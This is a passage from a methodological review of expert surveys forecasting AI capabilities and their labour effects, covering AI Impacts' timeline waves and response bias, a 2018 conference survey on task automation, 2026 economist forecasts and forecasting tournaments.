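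A change of opinion is therefore the best explanation for most of the drop in 2023. Other forecasters later moved to earlier dates too. Grace and colleagues report that the median year for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

However, a sharp revision doesn't necessarily make a forecast better. Forecasters who make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three intervals between waves. Three changes are too few to establish a pattern, and the first moved the date by only one year. Still, 2042 may not be the field's settled view, since 2060 looked equally settled in 2022.

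### The people who didn't answer

About 15% of invited authors took the survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. Critics have said that such response rates are too low to show what the field thinks. AI Impacts replies that they are ordinary for this kind of survey. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but found that researchers sending more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. Another survey of AI researchers, which recruited in a similar way, got over 4,000 responses, a rate of 4%.

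These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but the result could still have participation bias, since a whole class of surveys could be off in the same way. So many people didn't respond that even a moderate difference between their views and those of respondents would matter. The headline curve is an average, and respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the 85% who didn't respond would have given it 40% on average, the figure for everyone on the list would be about 41.5%, and the curve would reach 50% well after 2047.

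Most of the evidence suggests that there was no such difference, or only a small one. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which comes to around 500 people in 2023. Some 15,000 others never looked at a question, so the questions can't easily have put them off.

However, invitees could have recognised the organisers from the invitation, which showed the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier editions of the survey. The names and affiliations connect the team with the AI safety community (people who work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI). Grace accepts that members of that community are probably more likely to respond, and some wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. She also knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. But she notes that both groups are small,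 and that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates.

The survey data support her claim about the size of the effect. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and nearly everyone in the safety community would presumably say so. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, the remaining respondents would still have given it a 44% chance on average. Removing the whole group would delay the headline date by some years, but not to 2100.

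Sceptics who refuse to take part on principle would also have a limited effect. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents, which would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Grace thinks that estimate is too high. If it were correct, and these sceptics would have given HLMI a 20% chance by 2047 while all the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the average for the whole list would fall from 50% to about 47%.

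In 2023, AI Impacts also gathered what information it could about a large number of non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Most groups responded at similar rates, with two notable exceptions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people on the list. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Because this second group expects HLMI sooner, its underrepresentation makes the headline date too late, though probably not by much. If the group were 40% of the people invited, it would be about 34% of respondents. Correcting for that six-point gap would raise the estimated chance of HLMI by 2047 by only about two points, even with the generous 30-point difference assumed above.

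This kind of comparison can only cover traits that someone can look up. For example, it would miss a difference between researchers who think language models are close to human-level reasoning and researchers with the same training at the same university who don't.

One check for self-selection uses respondents' opinions instead of their biographies. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Hardly any of them can have taken part out of concern about the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that alarmed volunteers didn't produce the risk result. It is weaker evidence about the forecasts of dates, because how soon a person expects HLMI need not match how dangerous they think it is. Enthusiasm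 about AI could skew the forecasts of timing without affecting the median risk estimate.

People who start the survey but don't finish it could also bias the results. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, but in 2022 only 73% did, and the 13-year fall in the HLMI date depends on both years' estimates. The drop-outs probably didn't affect the date much. In both years, 62% of respondents gave usable HLMI answers, so if the team sent the same fraction of people to the question each time, most of those who dropped out in 2022 did so after answering it.

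### Missing companies and interested sponsors

Some of the best-informed researchers may not be on the list. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published less and less at the six venues in recent years, and the team behind the 2024 wave thinks these companies' employees are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio reports. The team accepts that its sample doesn't represent all AI experts or the AI industry.

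Paying or reminding people to respond can't fix this, because someone who publishes nothing is never invited. The omission probably makes the dates later. Heads of the leading AI companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and their staff may lean the same way. The staff have seen unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also have a financial stake in rapid progress and chose to work at companies that promise it, so including them would add bias as well as information. The omission also affects comparisons between waves. If researchers who expect HLMI soon have been leaving the pool, opinion has moved further than the fall from 2047 to 2042 suggests.

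Critics have also objected to the survey's funders and organizers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI, funded the 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts has published essays on its blog that present AI as a grave danger. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then introduce bias on purpose.

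Her reply addresses deliberate distortion, which few people would suspect. It doesn't rule out that a team with a shared outlook might unintentionally choose questions or wordings that favour certain answers. The better defence is that the team has put the questions and anonymised data online, where anyone can look for a slant and redo the analysis. The sponsors' outlook also can't easily explain why the dates moved between 2022 and 2023. The team used almost the same wording in both years, so a slant present in both surveys would affect both dates and largely cancel out of the difference.

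The same goes for participation bias, as long as it stays constant, but it may have changed in 2024. The response rate fell by a third from the year before. Answers about risk had been stable between 2022 and 2023, a sign that the same sort of people were responding, but in 2024 the median answer to the general question about extinction or a similar disaster doubled from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried during a year of rapid progress, or worried researchers may have made up a larger share of a smaller group of respondents. Either could also have brought the HLMI date forward.

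AI Impacts could test whether non-respondents would give different forecasts by surveying a sample of them. Müller and Bostrom tried this and got only three answers. AI Impacts could randomly select a few hundred of the roughly 18,000 people who didn't respond to its 2024 invitation, offer them several times the usual $50, and ask only for the three HLMI dates. If most of them answered and their curve also reached 50% in the early 2040s, the 10% response rate would matter much less.

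## Surveys of how much human work AI could do or will do

HLMI and FAOL both require machines that can do everything, so forecasts of when they will arrive don't show how much work AI could do before then. AI that could do half of all paid work would matter a great deal to workers and governments, even if the last few tasks took another century. Some surveys have therefore asked experts what share of human work AI could do by a given date. Others have asked how much AI will change work in practice, which depends on adoption, and their forecasts are far less dramatic.

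### Three conferences in the summer of 2018

The most detailed survey of feasibility is the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in 2018. They approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences. Two were ICML and IJCAI, large mainstream conferences held one after the other in Stockholm. The third was a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from the same AGI conference series.

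People who agreed to take part received a link by email and up to two reminders. The team collected 406 addresses and got 164 complete answers.

| Conference | Addresses | Complete answers | Rate from these counts | Rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Human-level AI | 120 | 45 | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| All | 406 | 164 | 40.4% | 40.4% |

The paper's rates for the separate conferences can't be right, because weighted by the number of addresses they would give an overall rate of 41.4%, not 40.4%. The 37.5% seems to have ended up in the wrong row. The error makes the human-level AI group look much more likely to answer than the others, when it was slightly less likely to.

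Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 40% completion rate also isn't comparable to AI Impacts' 15%, because they calculated it only among people who had already agreed to take part and given an address. They left out anyone who declined at the conference.

The survey began by asking what percentage of human tasks, meaning tasks people are paid to do, AI could feasibly do at the time (2018), in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%.

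The answers behind these medians varied enormously, covering the whole range of possible percentages, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". They saw a hint of consensus in how the answers were distributed. For the present and for five years ahead, most answers were low, with a tail of high ones. For ten years ahead, the pattern reversed. But percentages tend to do this when their median rises above 50, because no one can answer more than 100. The reversal shows that respondents expected progress, which was already clear from the medians, but not that they agreed.

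### Many narrow systems or one broad one

The respondents then estimated when AI would reach five milestones. Three of them required AI to do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks, but the tasks could be divided among many systems. The team calls these systems narrow because each could be built for a single task or class of tasks. The other two milestones required one broadly capable system, meaning a single algorithm, to do 90% or 99% of the tasks. The table shows the median answers in years from 2018.

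| Share of human tasks | Kind of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

These dates fit reasonably well with the percentages. If AI could do 40% of tasks after five years and 60% after ten, it would pass 50% after about seven and a half years. The median answer for when AI would have an even chance of reaching 50% was ten years. The difference of about two and a half years is small compared with the spread of individual answers.

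Requiring a single system delays the 90% milestone by seven and a half years but does not change the median date for an even chance of 99%. Perhaps respondents thought that only a general system could do the last and hardest tasks.

A broad system can't logically arrive before the narrow ones, because one system that does 90% of tasks also satisfies the question about AI systems collectively. The medians are consistent with this, but the means aren't. For a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks, the mean was 60.6 years for one broad system and 65.2 years for many narrow ones. A few very large answers can cause this. The two means may also be based on slightly different groups of people, because the team discarded unusable answers separately for each question.

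The team didn't ask when a single system could do 50% of tasks, because it couldn't imagine a broad system that could do only half of them. That omission looks odd now that one language model can translate, write software and draft contracts without being able to clean a room.

The journal version of the study, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), differs from the 2019 preprint in one important number. Its abstract gives a median of 15 years until there is a 10% chance of AI doing 99% of tasks, while the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broad one. The other figures in the abstract match the preprint, apart from 21.5% becoming 22%. The 15 years may come from the wrong column, since it is the preprint's figure for a broad system that does 90% of tasks, but a revised analysis could also explain the change. The discrepancy matters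 to anyone planning for unlikely but extreme outcomes, because it moves a one-in-ten chance from 2043 to 2033.

The journal version also describes the forecasts in stronger terms. The questionnaire asked when AI could do a share of tasks at least as well as a typical human, but the article's highlights refer to systems that "outperform humans" and to "90% labor displacement". Respondents didn't forecast displacement, which depends on whether employers use the systems and what the workers do next.

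### Who expected it sooner

To find out which respondents gave earlier dates, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic is associated with a difference in the answers when the others are held constant. They first dropped seven people whose jobs, in sales or journalism for example, didn't make them AI experts. That left 157. For each milestone, the model was

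log(F₅₀) = constant + role + region + conference + gender + error,

where F₅₀ is the number of years that the respondent gave for a 50% chance. The logarithm keeps a few huge answers from dominating and turns differences between groups into ratios. A second equation had the same right-hand side but used log(F₉₀ − F₁₀), the width of the respondent's range, as a measure of uncertainty. The team estimated the two equations together in case their errors were correlated. With identical predictors on both sides, this gives the same coefficients as two separate regressions.

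Attending the human-level AI conference mattered most. The table shows the coefficients for attendance and the ratios they imply if the logarithms are natural.

| Milestone | Coefficient for date | Ratio of dates | Coefficient for width | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | −0.378 | 0.69 | −0.527 | 0.59 |
| 90%, narrow | −0.676 | 0.51 | −0.855 | 0.43 |
| 90%, broad | −0.687 | 0.50 | −0.705 | 0.49 |
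| 99%, narrow | −0.624 | 0.54 | −0.624 | 0.54 |
| 99%, broad | −0.774 | 0.46 | −0.758 | 0.47 |

Attendees of the human-level AI conference expected the hardest milestone about 54% sooner than otherwise similar attendees of ICML and IJCAI, which would mean, for example, about 28 years instead of 60. The differences in dates for the four harder milestones are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.002). The evidence of a difference was weaker for the easiest milestone (p = 0.061).

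The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms are the default in R, which the team used, and they also fit the reported medians better. The journal version gives a median of 15 years among human-level AI attendees for an even chance of 90%. With natural logarithms, the coefficient implies that the other attendees typically said about 30 years, which is consistent with the overall median of 25. With base-10 logarithms, the others would have said about 70 years, which is hard to reconcile with that median because they made up nearly three quarters of the sample.

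Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that the human-level AI attendees were less uncertain. For the harder milestones, this is mostly because their dates were earlier. If one person answers 20, 40 and 80 years for the three probabilities and another answers 10, 20 and 40, the second person's range is half as wide because every answer is half as long. Both are equally uncertain in proportion to their dates. In the last three rows of the table, the widths likewise shrink in almost exactly the same proportion as the dates. The range is proportionally narrower only for the first two milestones, by about 15%.

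The same pattern appears in Müller and Bostrom's poll. It can't show which conference had the better forecasters, because early dates may reflect closer knowledge of the research as well as self-selection.

Most of the disagreement was between people at the same conferences. The model explains only 6% to 16% of the variation in the logged dates, depending on the milestone. Its other coefficients are less reliable. For example, the sample included only seven women. Also, with about a hundred coefficients to test, a few would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

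Even so, the estimates for region run counter to AI Impacts' finding that researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. For the hardest milestone, the coefficients are −0.154 for people living in Asia and −0.668 for people living in North America, so the North Americans gave dates about 40% sooner. The team didn't test that difference directly, its sample is much smaller than AI Impacts', and where people live may not be where they studied. Still, regional differences in one survey may not carry over to another.

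### "Never", and other extreme answers

Fifteen of the 164 people who finished the survey thought at least one milestone would never happen. All 15 gave that answer for both 99% milestones. Eight gave it for a broad system that does 90% of tasks, six for narrow systems that do 90%, and five for narrow systems that do half.

The questionnaire had no "never" option. The team treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and removed it from the calculations. If someone entered 1,000 years to mean "never", the calculations would have included that answer as an actual forecast.

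Leaving out the "never" answers makes the 99% milestones look somewhat closer. With 149 dated answers, the median is the 75th in order. If the 15 "never" answers count as later than all the others, the median falls between the 82nd and 83rd. The omission changes the median answer only modestly, but it affects the 90% dates more, because a person who thinks something is impossible can't give it a 90% chance by any date. A tenth of the sample held that view about 99% of tasks.

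The survey also included four questions about the near future, on driverless cars, the quality of DeepMind's upcoming results, and either a computer game or the American elections, depending on the conference. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such certainty a mistake unless the forecaster has inside information. They added a variable for this mistake to the regression to see whether the experts who made it also gave different long-term forecasts. Those experts differed from the rest in the width of their ranges for the 99% milestones but not detectably in their dates, and the effect of the conference remained. The team calls the exercise inconclusive.

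A 0% answer may reflect rounding rather than carelessness, for example by someone who thinks fully driverless cars have a 1% chance of going on sale within three years. The answers to a question about computing power are a stronger reason to doubt that respondents were careful with numbers. Respondents saw an OpenAI chart showing that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every three and a half months. As a group, they gave that trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years.

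Ten years at that pace is 34 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 20 billion. A training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost $20 quadrillion at the same prices, about 200 times the yearly output of the world economy. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper, the run would cost $20 trillion. Respondents probably expected the growth to continue without calculating what that implied. They may have answered the questions about human tasks in the same way.

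### A share of what?

The questions about tasks have a more basic problem, which is that a figure such as "60% of human tasks" has no defined total. More careful respondents couldn't have solved this, because nobody has a list of everything that people are paid to do. Even with a complete list, the percentage would depend on how much weight each task gets.

In a hypothetical economy with four tasks, driving takes up 50% of working hours and earns 30% of wages, bookkeeping takes 30% of hours and earns 25% of wages, architecture takes 15% and earns 20%, and surgery takes 5% and earns 25%. If AI can do only the driving, it can do 25% of tasks by number, 50% by hours and 30% by wages. If the person who drew up the list had split surgery into seven operations, the economy would have ten tasks and AI could do 10% of them, even though the AI and the work would be the same.

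The 2018 survey's definition of human tasks refers to "unique tasks". Taken literally, this counts each kind of task once, however many people do it. But few people know even roughly how many kinds of task exist, so respondents may have pictured hours of work, jobs, or whatever work they knew best. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could then give very different percentages. This may explain some of the wide spread in the answers, but the survey data can't show how much.

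This problem is even worse for the 90% and 99% milestones. The last 1% could be a few rare crafts or something that millions of people do every day, and the difference greatly affects how hard that work would be to automate and how much automating it would matter.

The closest thing to a list is O*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks that the US Department of Labor supports. Researchers have had people and language models rate its tasks for their "exposure" to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and as half a task if the model would need extra software to do so. Such ratings make the list explicit and open to correction. But they don't measure the same thing as the 2018 survey, because if AI cuts the time a person needs to write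 a report from four hours to two, the task counts as fully exposed even though AI can't do it alone.

### What could settle the forecast for 2028

The ten-year forecast of 60% is for 2028. One way to check it would be to give AI systems work that people have been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects and tests whether a client would accept the result.

A score on a test like that doesn't estimate the share of human tasks that AI can do. The test covers remote freelance work, so even a perfect score would leave out most physical work, such as laying bricks or washing patients. AI could also score low while being able to do a large share of tasks. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks and AI succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole project only 35% of the time (0.9^10), but a respondent to the 2018 survey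 might say that it can do 90% of the work.

Another way is to measure how much work machines already do. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026), a report by an association of human-resources professionals, puts 20% of US employment in jobs that are at least 50% automated. The average job could therefore be anywhere from 10% automated (if those jobs are exactly half automated and all others not at all) to almost 60% automated (if those jobs are completely automated and all others just under half).

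These figures cover automation in general, not only AI, and they describe what machines do now rather than what they could do. Since machines can generally do what they are already doing, 10% is a rough lower limit on what they could do. This limit would rule out very few of the 2018 answers.

A proper test would first define the total work that the percentage refers to. Researchers could draw 500 tasks at random from a list like O*NET, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the hours people spent on it in 2018. They would then have current AI systems attempt each task and compare the results with a typical worker's. If the systems matched the worker on 60% of the sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The test would be expensive, especially for tasks that need a robot. It would also settle the forecast only if work is measured in hours, which some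 respondents may not have had in mind.

Repeating the 2018 question wouldn't reliably track AI's progress, because it covers only tasks that people are "currently" paid to do. If machines took over all bookkeeping, nobody would be paid to do it any more, so it would no longer count. The automatable share could then fall even though AI had improved.

### How many working hours AI will assist

Questions about adoption have a clearer denominator because there are official counts of workers and hours worked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the general public. The share in November 2024 was about 4%.

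Karger and colleagues put a similar question to economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and the economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10.1%. Part of the difference from the LEAP experts' forecast comes from the baseline. The economists' survey used an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, so they expected the share to triple, while the LEAP experts expected it to grow by a factor of about 4.4. Tripling from the LEAP baseline would give about 12%. The remaining six points may reflect differences between the respondents or the months between the two surveys.

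Both forecasts are far below the 2018 figure of 60% of tasks, but they don't contradict it, because they concern adoption rather than feasibility. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a worker uses AI for ten hours of a 40-hour week, so that AI assists 25% of the time. If AI then learns to do those ten hours' work alone, the worker is left with 30 hours that involve no AI, and the share of assisted hours falls to zero. A forecast of assisted hours therefore measures AI's reach only as long as people stay involved in the work AI does.

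The economists expected AI to assist 40% of work hours in 2050. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected 62%, while the superforecasters expected 33% in the same scenario.

### What happens to the workforce

The question about hours was a small part of Karger and colleagues' study, which was mainly about how AI would affect the US economy. They contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

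Only 2.5% of the experts contacted ended up in the sample, a much lower rate than in any AI Impacts wave. But the survey required much more work, taking eight hours on average, and paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation list, and only 35% were from North America, although the questions were about the American economy. Weighting the answers to match the list by region and experience made little difference to the results. This weighting can't correct for a special interest in AI, which may have made economists more willing to spend a working day on the survey.

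The study separates forecasts about AI from forecasts about its effects. Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
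- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people can. Participants estimated the probability that each scenario would best match reality, then forecast economic outcomes under each scenario and overall.

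On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. These figures differ greatly from those of the 2018 survey, whose median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of all human tasks by 2028. The rapid scenario sets a stricter standard, because the 2018 questions didn't require AI to be as cheap as a person. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that experts in 2026 thought the earlier forecast had been too cautious.

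To measure the effect on work, Karger and colleagues asked about the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
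| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Even if machines surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect more than half of American adults to be in the labor force twenty years later. In this rapid scenario, participation falls by 7 points from its early 2026 level of 62%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. They get this figure by subtracting the slow scenario's decline of 2.8 points, which is mainly due to the ageing population. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the rapid scenario's decline, and 4.2% of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over is about 11 million people.

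"Lost jobs" describes that number only loosely. People who lose a job and keep looking for another stay in the labor force, so they don't lower the participation rate. The economists expected few such people, with unemployment at 6% in the rapid scenario in 2050. The AI company staff and policy researchers expected 8%.

The economists' most common explanation for why highly capable AI would have such limited effects on the economy by 2030 was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. SHRM offers some evidence of what slows it down. About 60% of US employment has at least one nontechnical barrier to replacing the worker, such as clients who prefer to deal with a person. Among jobs that are already at least half automated, the share is about three quarters. Perhaps it is higher because similar jobs without such barriers have already disappeared.

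Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may also have kept their forecasts close to historical data because the survey's interface displayed that data prominently. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect a bigger effect within a decade. Their median forecast has total US employment up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. A growing population normally pushes total employment up, so a 4% fall would mean a larger drop in the share of adults with jobs.

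### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham, who has compared published forecasts of AI's economic effects, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, rather than about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this with their own data and concluded the opposite.

They ask where the variation in the forecasts comes from. If one picks an AI scenario at random, then a forecaster, then one outcome from the range that forecaster considers possible, the result can vary because individual forecasters are unsure or because they disagree with each other. Forecasters can disagree about AI, giving the scenarios different probabilities and so arriving at different overall forecasts, or about the economy, expecting different outcomes within the same scenario.

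In economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2030, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario accounted for 11.6% of the total variation, and disagreement linked to the scenarios accounted for 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. For 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7% and 0.2%.

These numbers make the result look more decisive than it is. Each scenario covers a range of possible AI systems, so two people considering the rapid scenario may imagine different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because the written explanations showed similar assumptions. But they also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. The economists disagreed widely about the chance of the slow scenario. A quarter of them gave it less than 17%, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. Merging the scenarios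 counts most of that disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics.

The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Economists who agree about AI until then may still disagree about how it will develop over the following twenty years. One participant wrote that knowing the state of AI in 2030 would help very little in predicting its state in 2050. The calculation counts this disagreement about AI as economic too, so the 39.7% can't be taken at face value. The evidence for 2030 is better, and it suggests that economists who imagine the same AI still expect different effects on work.

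The LEAP panel answered the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in Karger and colleagues' sample, but expected the same 55% participation in 2050 if it happened. The overall forecast for 2050 was slightly higher, at 60.0% instead of 58.3%. Views about AI could still affect views about jobs. Moving ten points of probability to a scenario that lowers participation by about four points should lower the overall forecast by only 0.4 points, and a sample of 54 economists is far too small to detect that.

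## Panels and tournaments that question the same people repeatedly

AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each wave of its survey, so its results can change because different people answered. A panel avoids this by questioning the same people each time, so a change in their average answer means that at least some of them answered differently than before.

A panel also needs fewer people to measure a change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers and r the correlation between people's first and second answers. With two separate samples of n people each, the estimated average change has a variance of 2σ²/n. With a panel of n people, the variance is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, because each person's lasting optimism or caution cancels out. If r is 0.8, a panel of 100 people measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 500 each.

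The drawback of questioning the same people repeatedly is that some drop out. Dropouts can't cause a change in the answers of those who stay, but those who stay may not be typical of the original group.

### Researchers questioned in 2016 and again in 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forecasting AI Progress* what they believe was the first attempt to ask the same AI researchers the timing question twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. The HLMI question and its format were unchanged. The year by which these 49 people, as a group, gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey.

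Respondents answered in years from the present, so anyone who repeated their old numbers moved their predicted date three years later without changing their mind. The other 11 years of that shift come from a longer expected wait, which grew from about 46 years to 57.

The change was not statistically significant, but answers vary so much that 49 people were too few to show whether the panel's view had moved. A regression that Zhang and colleagues ran on a larger sample implies that the natural logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation (σ) of about 1.7, so an answer one standard deviation from the middle is about five times as long as the middle one, or a fifth as long. Suppose the correlation between each person's two answers (r) was 0.8, which is generous for guesses about such a distant event. A rough 95% range for the panel's 2019 date would then run from 2061 to 2096, so the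 panel's view might have moved by more than thirty years or not at all.

The two question formats also gave conflicting results. Answers became more cautious among people who estimated probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but showed no sign of change among those who estimated years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). If the field had lost confidence, both halves of the panel should have shown it. With two tests, there is about a 6% chance that at least one reaches p = 0.03 by luck.

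Those who stayed differed somewhat from those who left. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. This may be why the 49 matched respondents already gave a slightly later date in 2016 than the whole 2016 sample did, 2062 against 2058. (The 2058 is the same result that AI Impacts gives as 2061. Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently.)

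The team also surveyed new people, inviting all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, of whom 524 responded. The 289 with usable forecasts put a 50% chance at 2060, almost the same as the 2058 forecast from three years earlier. But they were forecasting a milestone that was easier to reach, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and didn't have to be cheaper. If opinion hadn't changed, the easier definition should have produced an earlier date. The lack of an earlier date hints, like the panel's result, that researchers had become a little more cautious, but the evidence is weak because respondents may have given little thought to the difference between "every" task and "almost all" tasks.

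The shorter-term milestones moved the other way, with the new sample giving earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 tasks. The predicted date for a bestselling novel by AI moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates became earlier even though the wording was stricter. Respondents in 2016 were asked when a laboratory could do the task, while those in 2019 were asked when one would have done it publicly.

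The returning respondents showed no such shift. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities expected longer waits than before (p = 0.041), perhaps because of the stricter wording. Only 41 people answered these questions in both years, with fewer than ten pairs of answers per task, so the contrast could be chance. Still, it suggests that dates can fall between two samples without individuals changing their minds. No one has compared returning respondents' answers to check whether the 13-year fall in AI Impacts' HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 came from people changing their minds.

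### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) questioned the same people repeatedly to find out what they would say after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The questions in that tournament were about geopolitics, not technology.

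The XPT ran in four stages over four months, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timing results with the institute. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, argued, and could revise their numbers until 31 October 2022. Each team summarized the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

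Forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also estimated the year in which a single system would meet four criteria for "advanced AI": pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament, with a 90% interval for the year.

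| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

After four months of discussion, the experts still thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and the two groups' dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart. Hadshar notes that the groups disagreed on most questions in the tournament, and most of all about AI. The final numbers don't show whether discussion narrowed the gap.

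These medians come from few people. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the question about advanced AI. The row for AI experts is based on nine people for that question and five for the one about AGI. Most tournament participants answered neither question.

The written summaries explain the gap better than the numbers do. One team traced its main disagreement to how much history people looked at. Those who expected AGI within a decade extrapolated from the previous year or two, when language models had improved remarkably. The others pointed to some 75 years of AI research, in which many confident predictions had failed. Some participants also thought larger models and more computing power would be enough, while others expected AGI to need a new idea. Four months was too short for events to settle either question.

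XPT forecasters also used other people's forecasts as evidence. One team cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey and saw reason to defer somewhat to Metaculus. To the extent that forecasters relied on these sources, agreement between the XPT's dates and theirs is weaker evidence that the dates are right.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey with no incentives or teamwork. Many more people answered, including 78 superforecasters and up to 59 experts. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. Both figures are well below what the same two groups had given for 2050 in the tournament, but the definition had changed. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation, while the tournament had required only a philosopher's statement.

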